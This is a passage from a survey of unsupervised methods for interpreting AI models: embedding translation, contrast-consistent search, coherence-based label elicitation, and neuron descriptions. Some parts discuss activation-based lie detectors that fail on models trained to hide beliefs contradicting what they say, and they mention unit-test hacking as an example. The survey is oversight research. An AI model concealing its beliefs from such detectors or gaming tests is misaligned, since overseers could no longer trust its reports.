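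Their second theorem assumes that some share α of all possible texts is nonsense in both languages, like "I died 3 times tomorrow", but makes no assumption about how sentences in the source language fit together. A wrong translator will sooner or later turn a sensible text into nonsense, which rules it out. With |Θ| candidate translators, |T| possible source texts and m sampled source texts, the error is at most on the order of log |Θ| / (α min(m, |T|)). The logarithm is roughly the number of bits needed to specify one translator, so this works when the translator is simple compared with the language. Here too, the error stops falling once m reaches |T|. A nearly matching lower bound shows that for some sets of candidates, no other method could do much better.

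Both theorems assume that the correct translator is among the candidates and that the prior never rules out a correct translation. Neither assumption is easy to guarantee for a neural network's internal states. We know a lot about what whales could plausibly be discussing, but researchers are still trying to find out much of what a language model could plausibly represent. A prior based on human writing would favour interpretations in which the model has human-sounding thoughts, whether or not it has them. Fluent and consistent output can't show that a translation is correct, because the method selects for fluency and consistency. Goldwasser and colleagues raise the possibility that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

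### An invented language for describing pictures

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, tried translation without pairs on a code that neural networks had invented. Earlier work such as *Translating Neuralese* had relied on people's messages from known situations. In Levy and colleagues' games, a sender network sees a photograph and sends six symbols from an alphabet of 64. A receiver network then has to pick out the photograph from ten candidates. There were four versions of the game, which differed in how the researchers chose the nine wrong candidates:

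| Game | Wrong candidates when the target is a giraffe | Receiver's accuracy | BLEU score of the translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any photographs, such as a fire hydrant | 80% | 6.85 |
| Inter-category | One from each of nine other categories, some of which may also contain a giraffe | 78% | 9.21 |
| Supercategory | Other animals, such as a cow | 77% | 6.08 |
| Category | Other giraffes | 71% | 7.41 |
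| Untrained networks, for comparison | – | 14% | 0.071 |

They trained the translator in three steps:

1. They started with a language model that had already learned from a large amount of English.
2. They trained it further on the networks' messages and on English captions, so that it would represent both in the same space.
3. They used back-translation and denoising. In back-translation, the model translates a caption into the code and learns to recover the original caption from the result, and it does the same in the other direction. In denoising, it learns to restore sentences after a program has shuffled, deleted or blanked out some of their words.

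At no point did the translator receive a message together with a caption of the same photograph. Levy and colleagues used the link between a message's photograph and that photograph's captions only to score the translations. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, in this case whichever of the photograph's five captions matched best. A score of 9.21 is poor by the standards of ordinary translation software, but the same system scored only 5.65 on Chinese captions, for which it had much less text. Levy and colleagues say that the translations usually captured the main objects but sometimes added details of their own. One caption mentions a laptop and another monitor on a table, and the translation has "a laptop and a mouse". In another case, a woman with a tennis racket became a man with a tennis racket. (Both examples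 come from the thousand translations with the highest scores.)

The comparison with untrained networks is less informative than the gap between 9.21 and 0.071 makes it look. With untrained networks, none of the word sequences in the translator's output had appeared in the English training text, so it evidently wasn't producing anything like a caption. Real captions attached to the wrong photographs would be a harder comparison, because they have the right style but no information about the picture. A separate score, which measures how well a text fits the photograph itself, is a better indication of how much the translations convey. The translations scored 0.19, compared with 0.15 for the untrained networks and 0.29 for real captions.

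The photographs in the games and the English captions also came from the same source, MSCOCO, a collection of 117,000 pictures of everyday scenes. Levy and colleagues kept the pairing between individual messages and captions out of the training, but the two sets still matched in overall subject matter. If one photograph in fifty shows a tennis court, about one message in fifty and one caption in fifty will be about tennis, and the translator can use this just as the reader of the weather strings used the rarity of wet days. The networks also received the photographs through a vision system already trained to sort pictures into categories that people had named, so their code was likely to follow distinctions that English has words for. For a language model's activations, nobody has a collection of English sentences known to describe the same things in the same proportions.

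Another difficulty is that the message may be about something the caption doesn't mention. Levy and colleagues suspect that in the category game, where all ten pictures show giraffes, the networks signalled things like the camera angle, the background or the size of the object. The translation "a giraffe standing in a field" would share many words with the caption even if the message meant "seen from the left". Andreas and Klein's test, which applied messages and descriptions to new scenes, would catch an error like this. For future work, Levy and colleagues suggest translating a message into English and back, then checking whether the receiver can still use it. But a translator could pass this check by always translating the message for "seen from the left" as "giraffe" and translating "giraffe" back into the same message.

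### Matching one model's vectors to another's

Research on embedding models is closer to the problem of interpreting activations, because activations are lists of numbers rather than strings of symbols. An embedding model turns a passage of text into a single vector and gives similar vectors to passages with similar meanings. Two embedding models usually give the same passage completely different vectors, much as two languages have different words for the same thing.

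Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translate between such models with a method they call vec2vec. They took two sets of a million passages with no passage in common, and ran one set through the first model and the other set through the second. A small network then learned to carry vectors from each space into a shared space and out again into either of the original two. Write F₁ for the route from the first model's space to the second's, and F₂ for the route back. The training pushed the network to meet four conditions:

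- A vector that goes into the shared space and back out to its own space should return unchanged.
- A vector x that goes to the other model's space and back should also return unchanged, so that the squared distance between F₂(F₁(x)) and x is small.
- A second network, which tries to tell translated vectors from real ones, should fail. The same applies to vectors from the two models once they are in the shared space.
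- Two vectors should be about as similar to each other after translation as before.

None of these conditions refers to a correct translation. A translator could meet the first two while turning every passage about cats into one about aeroplanes, as long as it turned them back again. The third and fourth exclude this only if the vectors around cat passages are arranged differently from those around aeroplane passages. In one test, the translator ranked the correct vector first among 8,192 candidates 91% of the time. This fell to zero when Jha and colleagues removed either the round-trip condition or the similarity condition.

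They tested all twenty translation directions between five text models. In six of them, the two models had the same underlying architecture, and their vectors already matched almost perfectly without translation. In the other fourteen, which are the real test, the cosine similarity between the two models' vectors for a passage was close to 0 without translation, where 1 means they point in the same direction. After translation it was between 0.74 and 0.87, and the correct vector ranked first between 82% and 100% of the time. This is strong evidence that the models' vectors share a great deal of structure, and that a program can find it without paired examples.

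The method was less reliable outside these conditions. Both sets of training passages came from the same collection, which draws on Wikipedia, so once again the two sides matched in subject matter. The translators mostly still did well on tweets. On medical records, the correct vector came first only 1% to 60% of the time in the same fourteen directions. For translations to and from CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, the range was 0% to 72%. Training was also unstable. With two unrelated models, only 3 of 15 attempts produced a translator that put the correct vector first at least 80% of the time. Someone without pairs couldn't calculate that percentage, and would need another way to tell the three good translators from the twelve bad ones.

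Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, attempted a harder match, between models of images and models of text. They averaged a vision model's vectors for many pictures of cats, many pictures of dogs and so on, and did the same for a language model's vectors for phrases about each category. A language model places "cat" closer to "dog" than to "airplane", and a vision model does the same with the pictures. Let Xᵢⱼ be the distance between categories i and j in the vision model and Yᵢⱼ the distance in the language model. The method looks for the pairing π that makes the two sets of distances as similar as possible:

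π* = the π that minimises Σᵢⱼ (difference between Xᵢⱼ and Y_π(i)π(j))

Ten categories allow 3,628,800 pairings, few enough for a computer to find the best one with certainty. With the best vision model, the pairing was 80% correct on one set of pictures and 100% on another set with the same ten categories, where guessing would give 10%. In a further test, a program sorted unlabelled pictures into clusters and then matched the clusters to words. It labelled up to 51.1% of the pictures correctly without ever having seen a picture with a label.

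In one comparison, methods that found the best-fitting pairing got every category right, while those that stopped at a fairly good fit got only 19% to 38% right. This is a serious problem for larger vocabularies, because the search for the best fit quickly becomes too hard to complete. Schnaus and colleagues did match larger sets, with high accuracy for many sets of fewer than 40 categories, but they chose categories that would match well by using the known pairing, which someone translating from structure alone wouldn't have. They also point out that several pairings may fit equally well if the distances are symmetrical, and that an abstract concept like "freedom of speech" may have no counterpart among images.

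### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis to explain why a model of pictures and a model of text would arrange their categories alike. It holds that as neural networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learned from. Pictures and sentences both come from the same world, so good models of either should end up with the same structure. Jha and colleagues propose a stronger version for models trained with the same kind of data and objective, in which a program can also learn to translate between the models without paired examples.

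The main evidence came from 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, Huh and colleagues found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model, and the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model. They counted how many items the two lists shared. The lists overlapped more when the language model was more capable.

Other researchers have found similar agreement. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share semantic distinctions that also agree with human judgements. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) trained a simulated agent to carry out instructions such as "pick up the blue key", so that its representations of the instructions came only from learning to act. The agent's representations were nearly as similar to those of several language models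 as the language models' representations were to one another. However, there were only 108 instructions, combining six phrases, three objects and six colours. Two instructions about a red ball share most of their words, so any system that processes the words is likely to place them close together.

Several studies in 2026 have narrowed the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that some of the apparent convergence is a by-product of model size. Some similarity scores rise when vectors have more dimensions, even if the vectors are unrelated. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so larger models have more chances to get a high score by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures many times and counted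 only similarity above what shuffled data would produce.

After this correction, the trend largely disappeared for measures that compare the whole arrangement of a space. On one such measure, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but it stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) supports this distinction, since the trend with model size weakens when shared neighbours count only if they are also at similar distances.

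Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that models agree closely even about neighbours. Among only 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so two models can have the same nearest neighbour for lack of alternatives. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour in a vision model may be another car in the same pose, while in a language model it may be a caption about the same make of car. When they increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the share of common neighbours among the top ten fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models with the same kind of data still shared between 0.35 and 0.62 of their neighbours in the larger collections, so the drop isn't just an effect of having more items.

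The agreement did hold up when the comparison used the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, which suggests that images and text share broad categories but differ in the detail. Gröger and colleagues' neighbourhoods were also about 1% of the collection, at ten items out of 1,024. Longer captions, which mention more of what is in each picture, improved the agreement, but the gains levelled off at between 100 and 250 words. At that point, image and text models reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between two vision models on a measure that compares the full ordering of distances. The upward trend also did not continue for recent language models when Koepke and colleagues ranked them by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

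The objections concern how far the agreement goes. They weaken the case for expecting blind matching to work for fine distinctions across different kinds of model, but they don't refute Schnaus and colleagues' results on ten categories or Jha and colleagues' results on text models. Koepke and colleagues note that the published successes come from restricted settings.

### Whether a match explains either model

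Suppose that a researcher did find a perfect match between the states of two models. If somebody already understood one of them, the match would carry that understanding across. This is how Jha and colleagues extracted information from vectors whose source text they treated as unknown. They translated the vectors into the space of a model that they could run on any text they liked, and then used existing tools to turn the results back into words. For some pairs of models, this revealed information about as many as 80% of a sample of 50 company emails. They had no pairs linking the two models, but they had as many pairs as they wanted linking the second model to English. Without those, they would have had a dictionary between two languages that nobody could read. (A philosopher who thinks that a state's meaning simply is its place in a web of relations would say that the dictionary already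 contains the meanings, although even then somebody would have to put them into words.)

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make the more general objection that agreement between models doesn't settle what either represents. In a puzzle they draw from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a state is active when an animal sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in poor light. We could say that the state represents dogs and is occasionally mistaken, or that it represents "a dog, or a horse in poor light" and is always right. If a second system has a state with the same pattern of activity, both descriptions fit it equally well, so the agreement gives no reason to prefer one. Landau and Keren think researchers need to look at how the rest of the system uses the state.

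Two models can also agree because they have the same faults. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and finds that their representations are most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning fails. The models agree mainly in how they process the input and much less in the steps that follow, and part of the agreement comes from their similar architecture. A researcher who took agreement as a sign that the models had understood a problem would be most confident about the problems on which their reasoning fails.

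Using structure alone to interpret a language model's suspicion that a user is lying would require a second space that people already understand and that arranges suspicions in the same way. The vectors of English sentences about suspicions are an obvious candidate, but an activation that occurs during a suspicion may not resemble the vector of a sentence describing one. The closest matches so far are between models of the same kind. Koepke and colleagues found that six language models ordered even very similar items almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. With a match that close, researchers could transfer an interpretation from one language model to another, whether or not the interpretation was correct.

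## Finding a model's judgement of truth by logical consistency

Matching one space to another only helps if people already understand the second one, whereas a search based on logical consistency doesn't need a second space. If a language model internally represents which statements are true, a researcher might be able to find that representation by looking for a state that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. This would be most useful where the model has computed a result that people can't check, or where its output differs from that result.

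### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned this idea into a method that they call contrast-consistent search. It needs a collection of yes-or-no questions but no answers to them:

1. They complete each question in both ways. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and exactly one of the two is right.
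2. They run both texts through the model and record the activation at the end of each.
3. They normalise the activations. The most obvious difference within a pair is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which reveals nothing about cats. To remove it, they subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" activations.
4. They train a linear probe to turn each normalised activation into a number between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the text is true. Call these numbers p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text.

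Training an ordinary probe would involve comparing p⁺ with the correct answer. Here, training minimises a penalty, or loss, that doesn't mention the answer:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first part is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The second is the confidence loss, which is zero when at least one of them is zero. Either part alone would have a useless solution:

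| Probe's verdict on a question | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly yes | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both texts are false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Almost certainly no | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The first and last rows have the same loss, so a probe that gets every answer wrong does as well as one that gets every answer right. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and reported the higher accuracy. This requires knowing the correct answers, and it means that no probe can score below 50%. They point out that conjunctions could in principle identify the true end of the scale without labels. If statements A and B lie at opposite ends, one of them is false, so "A and B" is false, and the end where it lands must be the false end. As with the wet and dry days,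 an asymmetry identifies the direction, but here the only outside knowledge needed is the meaning of "and", which is much safer to rely on than a guess about the climate.

Averaged across five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, after correcting for their tendency to favour one answer, and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues left a sixth model out of these averages because it had already trained on most of the questions. The models were small by today's standards, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. A test with misleading prompts was closer to the method's purpose. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's probe went from 82.1% to 83.8% on that model,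 as we would expect if it reads something that the misleading examples don't change.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

Burns and colleagues expected few other features to have the same logical structure as truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions has it. One such property is having an even number of letters. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so a probe for this property gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0. "Are dogs fish?" has 11, so the probe gives p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1. In both cases the two numbers sum to one and one of them is zero, so the loss is at its minimum of zero. A second theorem covers probes with less extreme outputs. Replacing p with 1 − p for both texts of a pair reverses the answer to that question and leaves a slightly corrected version of the loss unchanged. Doing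 this for selected questions can therefore turn a good probe into one that gives any chosen set of answers, with no increase in the corrected loss.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs don't show that training would ever find such a probe, or that a linear probe could represent it. A linear probe on a middle layer probably can't count letters. But the proofs do mean that when the method works, something other than the loss must single out truth. Farquhar and colleagues think the method finds whichever two-way distinction is most prominent in the activations, and tested this by adding distractions to the prompts.

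In the first experiment, the researchers asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, about the sentiment of film reviews, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. The probes then did no better than chance on sentiment, and many of them identified the inserted word every time. In the second, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and added at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion. In the third, the prompt explained that Alice is an anti-capitalist who gives the wrong topic for any text about a company, but it never stated her opinion on the text in question. Almost half the probes gave the wrong topic for companies and did well on everything else, although they differed from the other half only in their random starting values.

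Distractions had less effect on a model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The probes picked up Alice's opinion only after she had repeated it several times, and her anti-capitalism had no clear effect. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a simpler method that finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most and ignores consistency. Its answers agreed with those of contrast-consistent search more often than the two methods' accuracies alone would predict, so the results of contrast-consistent search may depend mostly on the pairs and rather little on the consistency requirement.

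Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes in the second experiment may not have tracked Alice's opinion. They could instead have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her sentence matched the one at the end of the prompt. Both interpretations remained possible even though the researchers had designed the distraction themselves and could show that the feature wasn't the review's sentiment.

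Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that probes could fail even without an added distraction. They tested a version of the LLaMA model on plain statements and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probes reached very low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In two of the three layers they had mostly learned to detect negation, which normalisation was supposed to prevent. At the last layer, their average output was 0.97 for sentences without "not" and 0.04 for sentences with it. The detailed figures come from a probe with an extra layer, which can use differences that remain after normalisation removes the averages. This would be harder with a linear probe, but Levinstein and Herrmann report that accuracy stayed low with a variety of methods.

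Better normalisation might fix that problem, but it wouldn't answer their other objection. A probe could give each statement the probability that it is both true and commonly believed, and give the statement's negation the probability that the statement is either false or not commonly believed. These probabilities always sum to one, so the probe would be perfectly consistent. It would differ from a probe for truth only on truths that few people believe, where reading a model's own judgement would be most valuable.

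The confidence loss also prevents the probe's outputs from reflecting the model's uncertainty, because it pushes them towards 0 and 1. If the model's confidence in a statement were 60%, outputs of 0.6 for the statement and 0.4 for its negation would give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 would give a loss of 0.0001.

### Four conditions for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask what else a state would need before it made sense to call it a belief. (Philosophers disagree about what beliefs are, and some accounts don't require an internal state at all.) They propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

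- **Accuracy.** The state is mostly right about things that people know and would expect the model to know.
- **Coherence.** It respects logic in general, including conjunctions, and doesn't change when a sentence is rephrased. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same value as "The dog is to the left of the cup".
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the state works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
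- **Use.** The model relies on the state, in the way that one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

Accuracy alone is too weak a test because researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and on those statements it can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for a property like "true and easy to verify online". Probes that scored over 80% on common facts fell to between 40% and 60% when Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences. Coherence alone is also too weak, for the reasons already given, but it can be tested where nobody knows the answer. For example, no one knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model that believed both that it does and that it doesn't would be incoherent.

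Testing whether a model uses a representation requires intervening on it. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella when asked what to take out in the rain. If shifting its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood made it recommend a newspaper instead, this would be evidence that the representation works as a belief. But it's generally hard to say what a model ought to do with a true belief, since a liar and an honest speaker both benefit from knowing the truth and then say opposite things.

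The accuracy condition restores a grounding signal for the easy cases. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language, where one starts with easy topics, such as whether it's raining, and leaves harder ones, such as monetary policy, for later. Extending the interpretation to cases that people can't check then depends on uniformity, which is the condition with the least support. The direction for truth seems to differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein call weak evidence against uniformity. Researchers can also test uniformity only across subjects where the answers are known, so extending it to subjects where they aren't always goes beyond the evidence.

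### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a different requirement to consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, doesn't look for a direction in activation space. It starts with a list of unlabelled statements and searches for the set of true-or-false labels with the highest score:

score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

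To measure mutual predictability, they hide one label, show the model all the other statements with their labels, and record the log probability the model gives the hidden label. They repeat this for every label and add up the results. The constant α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

The paper's example has four statements. The first is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the second is the reverse. The third is that hacking unit tests (cheating on a program's automatic checks) is more harmless than writing correct code, and the fourth is the reverse. Of the 16 ways to label them, only four make exactly one statement true in each pair. Two of these favour honest behaviour in one pair and dishonest behaviour in the other, so neither pair helps to predict the other. The remaining two are the labelling that people would give and its exact opposite. The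 model finds the first more probable because of what it has learned about the word "harmless". The method therefore relies on how people use words to resolve the ambiguity over which end means "true".

Real lists are far too long to try every labelling. The search begins with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a statement, gives it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others, repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so that a bad start doesn't trap it. Wen and colleagues then trained the model on the labels it had produced and compared the result with training on correct or human labels:

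| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximisation | Correct or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Telling true answers from common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Picking the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | – | 79.7% | 80.5% |

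People scored only 60% on the blog posts, so internal coherence maximisation recovered an ability that human labels could not have taught. Its comparison with contrast-consistent search is uneven, because it retrains the whole model while contrast-consistent search fits a small probe to fixed activations. It produces labels and a retrained model but doesn't identify any internal state, so it shows that a model contains enough information to make a distinction, but not where that information is or whether the model normally uses it.

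Wen and colleagues designed one task to be impossible. They pretended to prefer any poem that mentions the sun and used the method to label which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing, since mentioning the sun has no bearing on how the model rates poems. The method can only find concepts that are already salient, meaning that the model readily applies them to the task.

### Tests in 2026

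Later work has made the headline results look less remarkable. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found that showing a model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between its accuracy with no examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. Feeding the model's own predictions back to it as examples, while removing contradictions, closed 83% to 100% of the gap. These results used about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by roughly another ten percentage points, while the unsupervised methods gained much less or nothing.

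They also found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the correct labels, because it required all answers with the same true label to get the same predicted label. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers to the question of which is the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, so the model had to label them alike. Since London is obviously wrong, the model could correctly label Saint Petersburg as wrong without knowing anything about it. The 90.9% was therefore not achieved entirely without labels.

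When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the original code on Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished. Only someone who already had the correct labels could have known when to stop the search at its peak accuracy.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested contrast-consistent search and the feedback method, but not internal coherence maximisation, on less convenient data. One dataset contained political statements that a fact-checking site had rated. With a prompt about whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its correctness. The methods were also roughly as confident on political value judgements, which have no correct answer, as on solutions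 to maths problems. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures would go unnoticed in real use, because people turn to these methods when they have no labels to check the results against.

### How much logic can rule out

Answering each of ten questions both "Yes" and "No" gives twenty statements, which can be labelled true or false in about a million ways. Requiring exactly one statement in each pair to be true leaves 1,024 labellings. Adding conjunctions, disjunctions and paraphrases can't reduce this number if the questions are independent, because each of the 1,024 labellings determines consistent labels for the added statements. The added statements do rule out features that resemble truth only on simple statements. For example, whether a sentence has an even number of letters doesn't combine under "and" as truth does.

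Each remaining labelling describes a way the world could be, and one of them is correct. Others might describe the world according to a novel, a political party or Alice, provided her opinions are consistent. Burns has suggested that a model would contain few such alternatives, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what many groups and people believe.

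The evidence so far supports the doubt. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes it tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when they had to separate correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Every detector based on activations did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie.

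Many different labellings are logically consistent, so something else has to choose among them. Internal coherence maximisation uses the pretrained model, which has learned from human writing which statements belong together. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) therefore calls the whole process semi-supervised, even though the search itself uses no labels. The pretrained model has the same role as the prior in Goldwasser and colleagues' theory of translation, and the same weakness. If people are consistently wrong about something, the most coherent labelling may well repeat their mistake.

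A researcher looking for a model's suspicion that a user is lying could easily build the pairs by adding "The user is lying" and "The user is not lying" to the end of each conversation. A direction that gave the two statements opposite values might represent the model's judgement, what a typical reader would conclude, or whether the user's tone is defensive. To tell which, the researcher would need conversations in which these differ, and would need to know what the model itself had concluded in each one.

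## Describing neurons and features by the text that activates them

To use contrast-consistent search, a researcher must choose a property and write statements about it. A researcher can instead pick a neuron or feature, collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. This doesn't require a guess about what the network might represent, and a program can do it for millions of features. The method comes from research on image networks, where people had already labeled what was in the pictures.

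### From labelled images to a text corpus

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection of images called Broden, in which most pixels have labels such as "cat", "leg" and "black". They used it to interpret the units of image networks. (A unit here is a neuron that the network applies at every position in the picture.) For each unit, they took three steps:

1. They ran all the images through the network and recorded how strongly the unit responded at each position.
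2. They kept the positions with the strongest 0.5% of responses. These form a region M in the images.
3. They compared M with the region L that has a particular label, and repeated this for 1,197 concepts.

The score for a concept is the intersection over union, added up over the images:

IoU = (area in both M and L) / (area in M, L or both)

A unit counted as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score was above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. However, Bau and colleagues report that the choice of threshold did not affect how networks ranked against each other.

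In Network Dissection, raters also judged whether the labels described the image patches that activated each unit most. Among units that people could interpret at all, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last layer tested, compared with 91% of labels written by a person. In the first layer they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, partly because Broden has few labels for simple colours and textures. The method can't correctly label a unit whose concept is missing from Broden, and it can also choose the wrong concept from those available. It labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines", and a detector for horizontal lines would respond to many crosswalks.

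Another experiment bears on whether single neurons are the right thing to describe. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to a layer of 256 units, which replaced each unit with a blend of all of them without losing information. After the rotation, the number of concepts detected by at least one unit fell by 80%. In that network, at least, single units matched human concepts much better than arbitrary directions did.

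Broden's outlines are a grounding signal. People can also label text for properties such as language or grammar, but nobody can mark the words where a model's internal state amounts to suspicion, or list in advance every theme it might represent. Researchers who turned to language models therefore kept only the first half of the procedure. They collect the passages from a large corpus that produce the strongest responses, and a reader then examines those passages and proposes a description. Because the description is written after seeing the responses, it is a hypothesis that needs to be tested separately.

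### Predicting activations from a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both the reading and the test. They used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model:

1. They ran a large amount of text through GPT-2 XL and kept the passages that activated each neuron most.
2. They showed GPT-4 the passages with the neuron's activation at every word or word fragment, and asked for a short description.
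3. They gave GPT-4 the description and some passages without the activations, and asked it to predict the activations. This step is called simulation.
4. They scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, where 1 is a perfect match.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which three descriptions compete to explain one neuron:

| Word | Real activation | Predicted from "days of the week" | Predicted from "times when things happen" | Predicted from "travel" |
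|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ferry | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 9 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| morning | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.97** | **0.77** | **−0.29** |

The description "days of the week" easily scores highest, at 0.97, but "the word Tuesday" would have led to exactly the same predictions and the same score. Distinguishing the two would require a passage that mentions another day.

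OpenAI reported that in the original project, more than 1,000 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but according to *Circuit Insights* (2025), most later systems still use the same method.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 of the neurons with simulation scores of 0.8 or more. For each neuron, they wrote sentences containing words that fitted its description, and separately searched a corpus for words that activated it. The neurons were active on 64% of the words that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the words that activated the neurons. One neuron that GPT-4 had described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".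 Neurons with higher simulation scores didn't do better in the audit (the correlation was −0.1), although all of them had scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

A poor description can get a high score because five of the test passages contained the neuron's strongest activations and the other five were random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000", with the description "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of this description is wrong, but the score drops only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5%, and otherwise the description can get a perfect score.

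Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons for what their descriptions mention, for example by copying the value of a supposed "years" neuron from one prompt like "The year after 2023 is" to another. This had little or no effect on the answers, and they suspected that single neurons were the wrong level to study.

### Sparse autoencoders

Many researchers had the same suspicion. Neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and the leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in activation space. If so, the concepts are there but the neurons mix them. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to separate them. It is a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active features drawn from a large learned dictionary. Each feature f has one direction w that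 detects it and another direction d that it contributes to the reconstruction. For an activation h:

strength of f = w · h + b, or zero if that is negative

h ≈ the sum, over all features, of (strength of f) × d

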